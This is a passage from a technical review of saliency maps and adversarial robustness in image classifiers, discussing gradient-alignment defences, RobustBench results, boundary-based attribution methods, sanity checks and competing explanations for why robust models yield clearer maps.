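| ResNet-18, adversarial in max norm | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
| Vision transformer, class averages | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% |
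| Vision transformer, diffusion model | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.1% |
| Vision transformer, adversarial in max norm | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |

The ResNet-18 trained with class averages is the clearest evidence for the converse claim in l2, because its targets come directly from ordinary training images. The same method gave the vision transformer almost no robustness in the max norm. Ganz and colleagues suggest their method works better in l2 because the cosine is based on l2 lengths.

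The diffusion results are stronger but harder to interpret. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, an earlier workshop paper by the same group, warns that copying a robust model's gradients would make the argument circular, since matching a model's outputs and gradients approximates the model itself. A milder version of this objection applies to the diffusion model. It supplies the gradient of a classifier for noisy images as the target, and to be good, such a classifier has to ignore patterns that the noise hides. Although the new classifier never trains on noisy images, it learns from a model that did.

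Some comparisons also use weak baselines. Adding the alignment objective to TRADES raised robust accuracy from 43.54% to 45.78% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. RobustBench lists 53.08% for TRADES with the same architecture and almost the same limit, so part of the gain may come from making up for a poorly trained baseline.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested a related idea on ImageNet by aligning logit gradients with the edges in each image, without penalising gradient length. Their Swin-B reached a robust accuracy of 35.02% at 4/255, compared with 56% for adversarial training. They had first tried aligning the saliency map, which uses the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A ResNet-50 trained this way produced maps that closely matched the edges, with a cosine of 0.96, but its accuracy against PGD was 2.80%, compared with 1.04% for a standard network. The signs of its gradients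 flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels, which the absolute values conceal.

This is a clear counterexample to the claim that a recognisable saliency map guarantees robustness. RobustBench lists another likely counterexample, Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, which trains gradients to resemble natural images but has a robust accuracy of 0.26% on CIFAR-10. Greater robustness may not steadily improve perceptual alignment either. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) distinguishes weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness, which affect accuracy and perceptual alignment differently.

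### Alignment that misleads attacks

Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, trained loss gradients to point along the image itself. Their objective adds

Σ_i β_i [1 − cos(∇_{h_i} L, h_i)]

where h_i is the input to layer i or the features that the layer works with, and β_i sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss gradient is parallel to the image, a small change at right angles to the image does not alter the loss to first order. But the penalty does not limit the gradient's length, and the first-order argument does not cover larger changes.

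Lin and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and reported these accuracies under attack:

| Attack | Standard | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 74.57% |
| AutoPGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 57.82% |
| Square | 8.13% | 27.9% | 57.25% |
| AutoPGD aimed at chosen labels | 0% | 28.04% | 19.35% |

DeepDefense looks far better than adversarial training until the last row, where it does worse. An attacker can choose the most effective attack, so 19.35% is the relevant figure. The drop from 74.57% suggests that the loss gradient was pointing ordinary attacks in poor directions. Lin and colleagues themselves say that in these networks DeepFool searches along the image direction, in which most models are naturally robust.

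Their tests do not rule out vanishing gradients. The Square attack, which needs no gradients, also had little success against DeepDefense, but it was much weaker than the targeted attack. Lin and colleagues report neither gradient lengths nor attacks transferred from other networks, and they do not give the perturbation size for the figures in the table. Their reported accuracy of 86.34% for the standard network against AutoAttack cannot be right for a properly run test at the same perturbation size, because AutoAttack includes AutoPGD, which reduced the accuracy to 0.12% on its own. The experiments therefore do not support the claim that DeepDefense is more robust than adversarial training.

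### Current robust accuracy

RobustBench ranks defences on CIFAR-10 in the max norm at 8/255. Its table, as it stood in April 2026, has no entry from after 2024. The following selection shows how much the networks and their training data vary:

| Method | Network | Additional synthetic images | No attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | WideResNet-28-10 | None | 94.78% | 0% |
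| Curvature regularisation | ResNet-18 | None | 83.11% | 38.50% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| DyART | WideResNet-28-10 | 10 million | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| Highest-ranked entry | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The highest-ranked network is nearly as accurate on clean images as the standard one, but attacks still change its label for about a fifth of all test images. Robust accuracy has risen greatly since 2018 because of bigger networks and far more training images as well as better objectives, so the table does not separate out the contribution of each objective. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%, for a network with 75.22% accuracy on clean images. For ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 59.56% for an adversarially trained Swin-L at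 the smaller limit of 4/255.

These figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower them. The second-ranked CIFAR-10 network scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but attacks adapted to its design reduced this to 73.10%. For a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, a combination of gradient-based attacks and repeated Square attacks lowered robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

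## What does a saliency map say about the decision boundary?

A saliency map usually shows a gradient, but researchers use several different ones. The logit gradient, loss gradient, margin gradient and boundary normal can each rank an image's pixels differently, and only the boundary normal always describes the decision boundary.

### Four gradients at one image

The logit gradient of the predicted class shows which changes to the image would raise that class's score, regardless of the other scores. The loss gradient shows which changes would make the correct label less probable, taking all the other classes into account. The margin gradient shows which small changes to the image would alter the score gap between the predicted class and one chosen alternative. The boundary normal shows the same at the nearest point where the label flips.

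In the three-class example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the margin gradient against class 2 already lies along the boundary normal, because the logits are linear. Multiplying all the logits by the positive factor exp(u2 − x2) separates the two without moving any boundary. Here u2 is the second pixel of any image u, and x2 is its value in the original image x, so the probabilities at x stay the same. The table reverses the loss gradient so that it favours class 1, as the others do:

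| Gradient shown in the map | Original example | After the multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gradient of class 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Loss gradient, reversed | (0.425, −0.155) | (0.425, 0.270) |
| Margin gradient against class 2 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Boundary normal | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |

In the original example, the second pixel is missing from the logit map. After the multiplication, it becomes the more important pixel in the logit map but is missing from the margin map. The boundary normal gives both pixels equal weight before and after the multiplication.

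Many saliency maps show only the gradient's absolute values, which hides its direction. The margin gradient (1, −1) becomes (1, 1). In the original example, a step along (1, 1) raises the logits of classes 1 and 2 equally, so it doesn't change the margin.

Wang and Wang illustrate the difference between logit and probability heatmaps with a picture of a black-footed albatross. A network gave the correct species a probability of 0.221 and northern fulmar 0.731. They then blurred the areas marked as evidence against "albatross" in a Grad-CAM heatmap, which should have raised that label's probability. It fell below 0.05 when the heatmap was based on the logit, but rose to 0.835 when the heatmap was based on the softmax probability. They conclude that logit heatmaps are better at locating the object, while probability heatmaps are better at showing what distinguishes the classes.

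*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) addresses questions of the form "why P, rather than Q?" by combining the gradient of a loss with Grad-CAM. With a loss gradient, the answer depends on which label the loss uses. In the original three-class example, the gradient of −log p_2 is (0.575, −0.845), which is 11 degrees off the line of the margin gradient between classes 1 and 2, compared with 25 degrees for −log p_1. The angle is smaller for −log p_2 because class 1 is by far the strongest rival to class 2 and gets 88% of the weight.

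### Averages over a neighbourhood and along a path

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over N copies of an image with random noise added:

SG(x) = (1/N) Σ_i ∇f(x + ε_i)

Here f is the quantity being explained, such as a logit or margin function, and each ε_i is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. In a ReLU network, SmoothGrad averages the gradients of the activation regions, weighting each by the share of noisy copies that fall in that region.

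SmoothGrad can include information about a boundary that the gradient at the image does not contain. In the earlier ReLU example, F = 3 − x2 − 4 ReLU(x1 − 1) + ReLU(x2 − 2), the gradient at the image (0, 0) is 76 degrees off the normal at the nearest boundary point. With many noisy copies, SmoothGrad reduces this angle to 71 degrees for σ = 0.5, 43 degrees for σ = 1 and 20 degrees for σ = 2.

Smoothing does not always help. For F = x1 exp(x2) at (1, 0), the average gradient is exp(σ²/2) × (1, 1), which is 45 degrees off the boundary's normal at any noise level σ. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues point out in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017) that SmoothGrad can also average the maps from other saliency methods, and that it then inherits those methods' weaknesses.

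Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference image b, called the baseline, to the image x. It then multiplies each entry by the difference between the two images:

IG(x) = (x − b) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇f(b + t(x − b)) dt

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The entries of the result sum to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness, so the map divides the difference in output among the pixels. In a ReLU network, the integral weights each activation region's gradient by the share of the path that lies in that region.

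Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so its map need not be perpendicular to any boundary, even for a linear model. In the two-pixel model with weights (3, 4) and bias −2, the image (0.8, 0.9) has a score of 4. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (2.4, 3.6), and the second pixel looks more important. With a white baseline, it gives (−0.6, −0.4), and the first pixel looks more important, although the boundary and its normal have not changed.

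Kindermans and colleagues showed how much the baseline matters by building two networks for handwritten digits. The first took pixel values from 0 to 1. The second took the same images with 1 subtracted from every value, and its first-layer biases compensated for the shift. The two networks therefore had the same outputs and the same plain gradient maps. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of all zeros gave different maps, because zero means black in the first network and white in the second. Using the darkest value in the data as the baseline removed the difference. When the shift was a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps for every baseline they tried.

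This objection is weaker than it looks, because shifting the baseline together with the image would leave x − b unchanged. But it does show that a user has to know what the baseline represents for the network.

### Maps based on the nearest boundary point

Wang and colleagues proposed two methods that use the boundary itself. Both begin by searching for the adversarial example x′ nearest to the image:

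- The boundary-based saliency map (BSM) is the gradient of the original class's logit, computed at x′ instead of x.
- Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) is Integrated Gradients with x′ as the baseline.

BIG removes the need to choose a baseline by hand. Its baseline also moves with the image when the pixel values are shifted, so the shifts that Kindermans and colleagues used should not affect BIG. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the network labels a picture of a black dog and a white dog "Labrador retriever". Integrated Gradients with a black baseline attributed the label to the white dog's body, while BIG mainly highlighted the black dog. Masking parts of the picture supported BIG's attribution, but this is a single case.

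In the two-pixel linear model, the nearest boundary point is (0.32, 0.26), and BIG gives (1.44, 2.56). In general, for a linear model with two classes,

BIG_i = F w_i² / ‖w‖²

In a linear model, the step from the boundary to the image and the gradient are both proportional to the weight vector w. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) multiplies the two, so each pixel's value is proportional to its squared weight and is never negative for a correctly labelled image. In a deep network, the step and the average gradient differ in direction, but positive values should still outweigh negative ones if the two directions are similar.

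Wang and colleagues tested the methods on their 1,500 ImageNet pictures, using the standard ResNet-50 and the robust one trained in l2. People had drawn a box around the labelled object in each picture. Overlap is the number of positive pixels inside the box divided by the number of pixels that are positive, inside the box, or both. Share in box is the fraction of the map's total positive value inside the box. Positive share compares the sum of positive values inside the box with the sum of absolute values there. Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), an earlier method by Deng Pan and others, adds up gradients along the winding path of a PGD attack.

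| Method | Standard: overlap | Standard: share in box | Standard: positive share | Robust: overlap | Robust: share in box | Robust: positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gradient | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| BSM | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
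| AGI | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| BIG | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

BIG also scored highest on a fourth measure, which rewards large values close to the map's centre of mass. Wang and colleagues conclude that BIG locates relevant features better than the other methods. BSM did no better than the ordinary logit gradient, and they infer that one piece of the boundary does not capture enough information. Another possible reason is that BSM uses a logit gradient instead of the boundary normal.

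Two of the three measures in the table favour maps with many positive values. If a share q of the pixels is positive, scattered at random, and the box covers a share u of the picture, the expected overlap is about

qu / (u + q(1 − u))

With q = 0.5 and u = 0.47, this overlap is 0.32, close to the logit gradient's score. Raising q to 0.7 increases it to 0.39, slightly above BIG's score for the standard model, although the map is no better at locating anything. A map with the same positive value at every pixel would have an overlap of 0.47 and a positive share of 1, both higher than BIG's. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that BIG's high positive share may come partly from its baseline.

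The share in the box doesn't have this problem. On this measure, BIG scored about the same as SmoothGrad for the standard model and clearly higher than every other method for the robust one. This is the best evidence in the table that BIG's maps concentrate on the object.

### Why overlap with the object is not enough

A map can cover the object without being faithful to the network. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would mark the water and get a low score. Wang and Wang warn that people tend to prefer maps that resemble the object, and that a simple outline detector would do well by that standard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many boxes miss relevant objects or include too much background.

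The boundary search adds another source of error. Finding the exact nearest boundary point of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. A single attack can be far off. In Wang and colleagues' results for the standard CIFAR-10 network, PGD alone found points at an average distance of 0.412, and adding Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced this to 0.120. On ImageNet, more than a quarter of the searches failed for both networks in the table.

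Even a perfect search for the nearest boundary might not give the explanation a user wants, because a standard network's nearest boundary usually lies off the data manifold, and an accurate picture of its normal may look like faint noise. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) raises a related concern that AGI may focus too much on sensitivity to small perturbations and neglect features that matter in normal images. *MFABA* (2023) builds on BIG with a second-order approximation of the loss and reports more faithful maps, but a better approximation does not address that concern.

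### Comparing the maps of all classes

A single map shows one direction, but the angles between maps for different classes carry further information. In *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis*, Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) use these angles to detect untrustworthy predictions. For each class i, they compute the loss gradient as if i were the correct label, keep only the signs of its entries, and calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of the resulting sign vectors.

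For correctly classified images, the maps of the rival classes mostly pointed the same way, and the predicted class's map pointed the opposite way. For adversarial examples and unfamiliar images, the rivals' maps agreed less. The formula for the loss gradient partly explains the pattern. Let L_i = −log p_i be the loss for label i. Then

Σ_i p_i ∇L_i = 0

so the predicted class's gradient, before taking signs, is always exactly opposite to a weighted sum of the others. The informative part is how well the rivals agree with each other. When the network is confident in class y, the gradient for rival i is approximately ∇z_y − ∇z_i, the margin gradient between them. All the rivals' gradients then share the term ∇z_y. If the logit gradients are at right angles to each other and all equally long, the cosine between two such margin gradients is 0.5. If ∇z_y is three times as long as the others,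 it is 0.9. High agreement may therefore indicate that one class's logit gradient dominates.

Schwinn and colleagues summarised the cosines in ten statistics, such as their mean and spread, and trained a simple anomaly detector on correctly classified training images only. They compared it with using the highest softmax probability and with a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the network's internal features are. For CIFAR-10 and a 56-layer ResNet, the table gives the share of suspect images that each method caught while accepting 95% of the clean ones:

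| Suspect images | Softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance | Angles between maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 0.0% | 85.9% | 92.6% |
| Low-confidence attack | 97.5% | 90.8% | 93.2% |
| Rotated and misclassified | 55.1% | 73.2% | 84.5% |
| Images from other sources | 77.2% | 88.2% | 84.2% |

PGD makes the network highly confident in a wrong label, so the softmax probability doesn't reveal the attack. The low-confidence attack stops at the decision boundary, where the low softmax probability makes it easy to detect. The angles detected both attacks fairly well, although the Mahalanobis detector, which was trained on adversarial examples, was better at detecting images from other sources.

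An attacker who knows about the detector can try to imitate the angles of a clean image. Schwinn and colleagues built such an attack, and the detector's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 69.7%. The attack changed the label of only 1,354 of 10,000 images, whereas ordinary PGD changed all of them. The low number could mean that the angles are hard to imitate or that the attack was weak. Schwinn and colleagues invite others to try stronger attacks.

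The method uses one gradient for each class, but on CIFAR-100 the gradients for the five most probable classes worked almost as well as all 100. With five classes, the detector had a 97.7% probability of ranking a random clean image as more trustworthy than a random suspect one, compared with 98.0% with all 100. An alternative test that used only the predicted class's gradient did not work well on CIFAR-10.

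### How far a gradient's predictions hold

Using a saliency map to predict what would happen if part of the image changed assumes that the gradient stays accurate for changes of that size. Puhan and Priya (2026), in *Understanding the Effect of Visual Attention in CNNs*, tested this assumption in convolutional networks (CNNs), which detect small local patterns across an image. They studied attention modules, which multiply a network's internal features by weights that strengthen some and weaken others.

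If h is the list of features before the module and δ is the change it makes, the first-order prediction for the margin function between the correct class and its strongest rival is

predicted change = ∇_h F · δ

Puhan and Priya compared this with the actual change when they switched the module on. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with two kinds of module, SimAM and CBAM. In one experiment, they put a single module at the end of one of the four stages of a ResNet-18:

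| Position of module | Correlation, SimAM | Average error, SimAM | Correlation, CBAM | Average error, CBAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | −0.16 | 21.67 | −0.04 | 11.16 |
| Stage 2 | 0.28 | 7.45 | 0.68 | 14.39 |
| Stage 3 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 5.32 |
| Stage 4 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The errors are in logit units. With SimAM at stage 1, the gradient got even the direction of the change right for only 35% of the images. At stage 4, its predictions were almost perfect. Networks with a module in every block gave similar results for the last module, with correlations between 0.90 and 1.00 across five architectures.

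The success at stage 4 is unsurprising because only one layer of ReLU units follows the module, and the rest of the path to the logits is linear. The failure at stage 1 is more informative for saliency maps because the pixels are even farther from the output. However, attention modules can change features greatly, and a gradient that fails for large changes may still be accurate for small ones. Puhan and Priya did not vary the size of the changes, so their results do not separate the effects of size and depth. The results are encouraging for Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer.

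### Randomisation tests

A map that doesn't depend on what the network has learned cannot describe its decision boundary. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this dependence in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and checks whether the map changes. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

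Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation modifies the gradient by setting negative values to zero as it passes back through each ReLU. It failed the first test because its maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, a bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients maps, but the signs of the values were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost at once when they kept the signs, but stayed high when they used absolute values. The multiplication by x − b explains this, because it leaves the outline of the image on the map whatever the gradient is. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*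 (2021) also found that the correlation for Integrated Gradients fell to near zero after randomising only the last layer.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps don't necessarily mean that the method is faulty. The paper uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good method should mark different objects for the two networks. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this test, so the original failure does not prove that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network in every task.

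A saliency map can pass the tests without aligning with the boundary normal. In the three-class example, the logit gradient would change if someone randomised the weights, yet it is 45 degrees off the normal. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a new transformer, finds that the maps change and concludes that they show what the model really sees. The result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

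Judging maps by eye is also a problem because their appearance depends on how one draws them. Eriksson and colleagues closely reproduced Wang and Wang's measurements, but the new heatmaps had much larger negative areas, probably because Wang and Wang did not explain how they had turned numbers into colours.

### What a user can infer

A plain gradient map shows how one chosen output would respond to a very small change in each pixel. A user can treat the map as the normal to the nearest decision boundary only if it shows the signed gradient of the margin between the predicted class and the class across that boundary. The gradient must also keep nearly the same direction all the way to the boundary.

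A user can partly check this last condition by moving the image against the margin gradient until the label changes, locating the crossing by bisection, and computing the margin gradient again there. A small angle between the two gradients means the map is nearly parallel to the boundary's normal at that crossing. A small angle doesn't rule out a closer boundary in another direction.

Neither reading identifies the cause of a decision. Suppose two pixels have values between 0 and 1 and the margin function is

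F = 0.5 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

At the image (1, 1), the ReLU unit is off, so the gradient is zero and the saliency map is blank, even though the label depends entirely on these two pixels. Darkening either pixel alone leaves the margin at 0.5, but darkening both changes the label. The normal at the nearest boundary point, (0.25, 0.25), gives the pixels equal, nonzero weight, and so does Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. With a white baseline, which is the image itself, the Integrated Gradients map is also blank.

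To find out whether part of a photograph is responsible for its label, one has to change that part and classify the new image. The answer depends on what replaces the part, so Wang and Wang repeated their tests with blurring, black pixels and the average colour. Their main result held for all three.

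## Why do robust models have clearer saliency maps?

A gradient map of a standard model often looks like noise scattered over the whole picture. A robust model's map tends to have fewer large values, and these usually trace the shape of the labelled object. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, credit this observation to earlier papers, several from 2019. They find it surprising because the adversarial training objective doesn't mention interpretability.

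A map can be clear in several ways. It can concentrate on the object, resemble a natural image or have few nonzero entries, and a map with one of these properties may lack the others. This is partly why researchers have proposed different explanations:

| Explanation | What robust training does to the gradient | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary normals | Brings it closer to the normal at the nearest boundary point | Maps are clearest where gradient and normal agree |
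| Image alignment | Turns it towards the image itself | Maps resemble the whole picture, background included |
| Off-manifold insensitivity | Shrinks the part perpendicular to the data manifold | Maps look like changes to a natural image |
| Implicit density model | Makes it point towards more typical images of the class | Following it produces recognisable images |
| Sparsity | Reduces its l1 norm | Max-norm training gives sparse maps, but l2 training need not |

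### Gradients closer to boundary normals

Wang and colleagues argue that robust models have clearer maps because their gradients lie closer to boundary normals. Their proposition about the turning of the gradient concerns only the agreement between the two. To link agreement with clarity, they compared images within a single standard ResNet-50. They measured agreement by the gap between the map at the image and its boundary-based counterpart, with a smaller gap counting as better agreement. They then correlated agreement with four scores for how well the map located the object:

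| Map and counterpart | Overlap | Share in box | Positive share | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient and BSM | 0.40 | 0.46 | −0.19 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients and BIG | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients and AGI | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

The highest correlation, 0.46, accounts for about 21% of the variation between images. For the plain gradient, two of the four scores show almost no correlation or a negative one. Wang and colleagues suggest that these two scores may depend on the choice of baseline, but a plain gradient has no baseline.

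The gap also depends on gradient length, so the correlations may exist partly because maps with short gradients locate objects better. Because all the images went through one standard model, the correlations do not show what robust training changes.

Bringing gradients closer to boundary normals can make maps clearer only if the normals are clear. In both the standard and the robust model, BSM placed no more of its positive value inside the box than the plain gradient did. Both maps did better in the robust model, so the difference between the models must come from something that affects both gradients. The test is imperfect, since it used logit gradients and many of the boundary searches failed, but it suggests that we need some explanation other than agreement with the gradient for why robust models have clearer normals.

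### Gradients closer to the image itself

Christian Etmann and others proposed in 2019 that robust models have gradients more closely aligned with their input images. The reason is easiest to see in a linear model with two classes and no constant term, F = w · x. Its boundary distance in l2 is

d = |w · x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ |cos φ|

where φ is the angle between the image and the gradient w. For images of the same length, a larger distance therefore means a gradient closer to the line through the image, and a map that looks more like the picture.

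A constant term b weakens this link, because the distance becomes |w · x + b| / ‖w‖. In the two-pixel model with w = (3, 4) and b = −2, the image (0.8, 0.9) is 0.8 from the boundary, but the formula without b gives 1.2. The angle between the gradient and the image is 5 degrees. If we subtract 1 from every pixel value, so that white becomes zero, the image becomes (−0.2, −0.1). Changing b to 5 compensates for this shift and keeps every label, gradient and distance the same, but the angle becomes 153 degrees. Alignment with the image therefore depends on which colour zero represents.

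Within an activation region of a ReLU network, the margin function has the same form:

F(x) = ∇F(x) · x + b(x)

The offset b(x) is constant within each region but differs between regions. Two networks can have margin gradients of equal length, at equal angles to the image, and still have different boundary distances because their offsets differ. The link between the saliency map and boundary distance weakens further if the gradient changes before the boundary, or if the map shows a logit gradient instead of the margin gradient.

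The effect is also small at realistic distances. A CIFAR-10 image with every value at 0.5 has a length of 27.7. Wang and colleagues found boundary points at average distances of 0.12 for a standard model and 1.10 for a robust one. With no constant term, these distances would give cosines of about 0.004 and 0.04 between the gradient and the image. Only 0.16% of the robust gradient's squared length would lie along the image, far too little to make the map resemble the image.

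Results for deep networks are mixed. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues found that robustness and this kind of alignment rose together in adversarially trained networks. Lin and colleagues trained a network's gradients directly to align with the image, but the network was still vulnerable to attacks aimed at chosen labels.

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* examines the extreme case, in which every logit gradient at a training image is a multiple of that image. The paper calls this normal alignment, although its definition compares the gradient with the image, not with the normal to a decision boundary. It calls a dataset sparse if networks with this property can change the loss on one training image without changing the loss on the others. For sparse data and a convex, smooth loss, it proves that normal alignment gives the lowest training loss when the logit gradients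 and offsets are limited in size.

A second theorem states that normal alignment also gives the greatest possible robustness. The main step is short. If the offset of the margin function is at most λ times the length of its gradient, then

d = (∇F · x + b) / ‖∇F‖ ≤ ‖x‖ + λ

The upper limit requires a gradient that points along x. However, d here is the distance to the boundary that the linear formula at x would give if it held over the whole space, so the theorem doesn't account for changes in the gradient away from x. Real networks are also far from this optimum, where the distance is at least the length of the image, so the label would not change until the image had faded to black. For the grey CIFAR-10 image, that distance is 27.7 or more, compared with the measured average of 1.10.

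In the paper's experiments, normal alignment fell when a digit classifier was trained on a larger number of artificially varied copies of its images. It rose with network size for robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks. If more data weakens alignment, then alignment cannot easily explain the clear maps of robust models trained on millions of additional images. A gradient exactly parallel to the image would also reproduce the background as faithfully as the object.

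### Insensitivity off the data manifold

The margin gradient has a part along the data manifold, g_on, and a part perpendicular to it, g_off. Suppose we add random noise in the perpendicular directions only, with standard deviation σ in each. To first order, the average squared change in the margin is

σ² ‖g_off‖²

A network that is insensitive to such noise must therefore have a small g_off. The remaining component, g_on, points towards other natural images, so it tends to look like a meaningful change. Adversarial training could shrink g_off because, to first order, it penalises the length of the whole gradient. The network needs g_on to separate the training images, but training can often shrink g_off without reducing accuracy on them.

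Suraj Srinivas, Sebastian Bordt and Himabindu Lakkaraju developed this idea in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) using the signal manifold, which contains only the parts of the data that matter to the task. Smith, Torp and Breuer summarise the main result in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026). The best possible classifier has gradients on the signal manifold if and only if it is robust to changes off it. In experiments, several forms of robust training produced this robustness along with recognisable gradients.

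Testing the explanation requires knowing the manifold. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, solved this problem by making their own images. They trained a generative network on handwritten digits and used it to produce new digits with 1,024 pixels from only ten hidden numbers. At each digit, the ten directions in which these numbers can move it define the tangent space, the flat space that touches the manifold there. They then trained classifiers on the new digits and measured the share of the logit gradient in the tangent space:

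share = ‖g_on‖ / ‖g‖

The share of the gradient's length that lies along the image manifold is the reciprocal of the ratio R that Shamir and colleagues used to study adversarial examples. For a random direction, this share is about √(10/1024), or 0.10. It averaged 0.31 for the standard model and 0.68 for a model adversarially trained in l2. Measured by squared length, the share rose from about 10% to 46%, so slightly more than half of the robust gradient still lay off the manifold. Adversarial training also raised the share on the other datasets tested, although for photographs the tangent space could only be estimated with an autoencoder.

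During standard training, the on-manifold share of the gradient started at the random level, rose quickly and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the fall. This suggests that standard training adds off-manifold gradient in its later stages, although the share would also fall if the on-manifold component, g_on, shrank.

Bordt and colleagues then asked people to compare pairs of maps without telling them what the maps were:

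| Comparison | Average shares in tangent space | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: plain gradient or gradient times image | 0.27 and 0.43 | 36 and 217 of 300 |
| Digits: perpendicular part or tangent part of a map | 0 and 1 | 0 and 580 of 600 |
| Digits: two randomly chosen maps of the same image | 0.32 and 0.38 | 143 and 315 of 600 |

The CIFAR-10 result is hard to interpret, because multiplying a gradient by the image puts the image's outline on the map. The second comparison is also weak evidence, because the generative network can only make digit-like changes, so any direction in the tangent space looks structured, even a random one. The last comparison is the most useful, and people still preferred the map with the larger share by about two to one. However, they were asked only which map looked more structured, and none of the comparisons was between a robust model and a standard one.

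High accuracy alone does not produce the same alignment. Bordt and colleagues prove that a network can classify every test image correctly while almost half of its gradients lie in the tangent space and almost half are perpendicular to it. Of the five explanations, off-manifold insensitivity has the most direct support, because it specifies what robust training removes and researchers can measure this exactly on the generated digits.

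### An implicit density model

Srinivas and Fleuret offer an explanation that begins with the logits of any classifier. We can define a probability density over images and classes by

p(x, k) = exp(z_k(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives back the softmax probabilities. If every class is equally common, then

∇ log p(x | k) = ∇z_k(x)

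The logit gradient thus points towards images that are more typical of class k under this implicit model. If the model is close to the true distribution of images, the gradient should resemble a realistic change to the image.

They tested the idea with score matching, a method for fitting the gradient of a log density to data without computing Z. It minimises the average, over the training images, of

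Σ_j ∂²z_y/∂x_j² + ½ ‖∇z_y‖²

Lowering the first term makes the logit bend downwards around the training images, and lowering the second makes it flat at those images. Together, these changes put peaks of the density there. The second derivatives in the first term take a lot of computation, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimated the term from the average change in the logit when they added slight noise to the image. They also penalised very large values of this term to keep training stable.

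They trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. One used score matching, and another, called anti-score-matching, pushed the first term up to a limit. A third penalised only the length of the logit gradient. To see what each network's gradients encoded, they started from random inputs, followed the gradient of a class's logit and asked a separately trained classifier to name the result:

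| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Score matching improved the generated images but lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, and anti-score-matching made the images much worse. The gradient maps ranked in the same order when judged by eye. This is good evidence that fitting the implicit density model affects how gradients look.

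The gradient penalty did even better, with a smaller loss of accuracy. Srinivas and Fleuret infer that it fits the density model even though it was not designed to, but they do not explain why. A simpler possibility is that smaller gradients are enough to make saliency maps clearer. The second term of the score-matching objective contains a gradient penalty, so the experiment does not show that the rest of the density model is needed.

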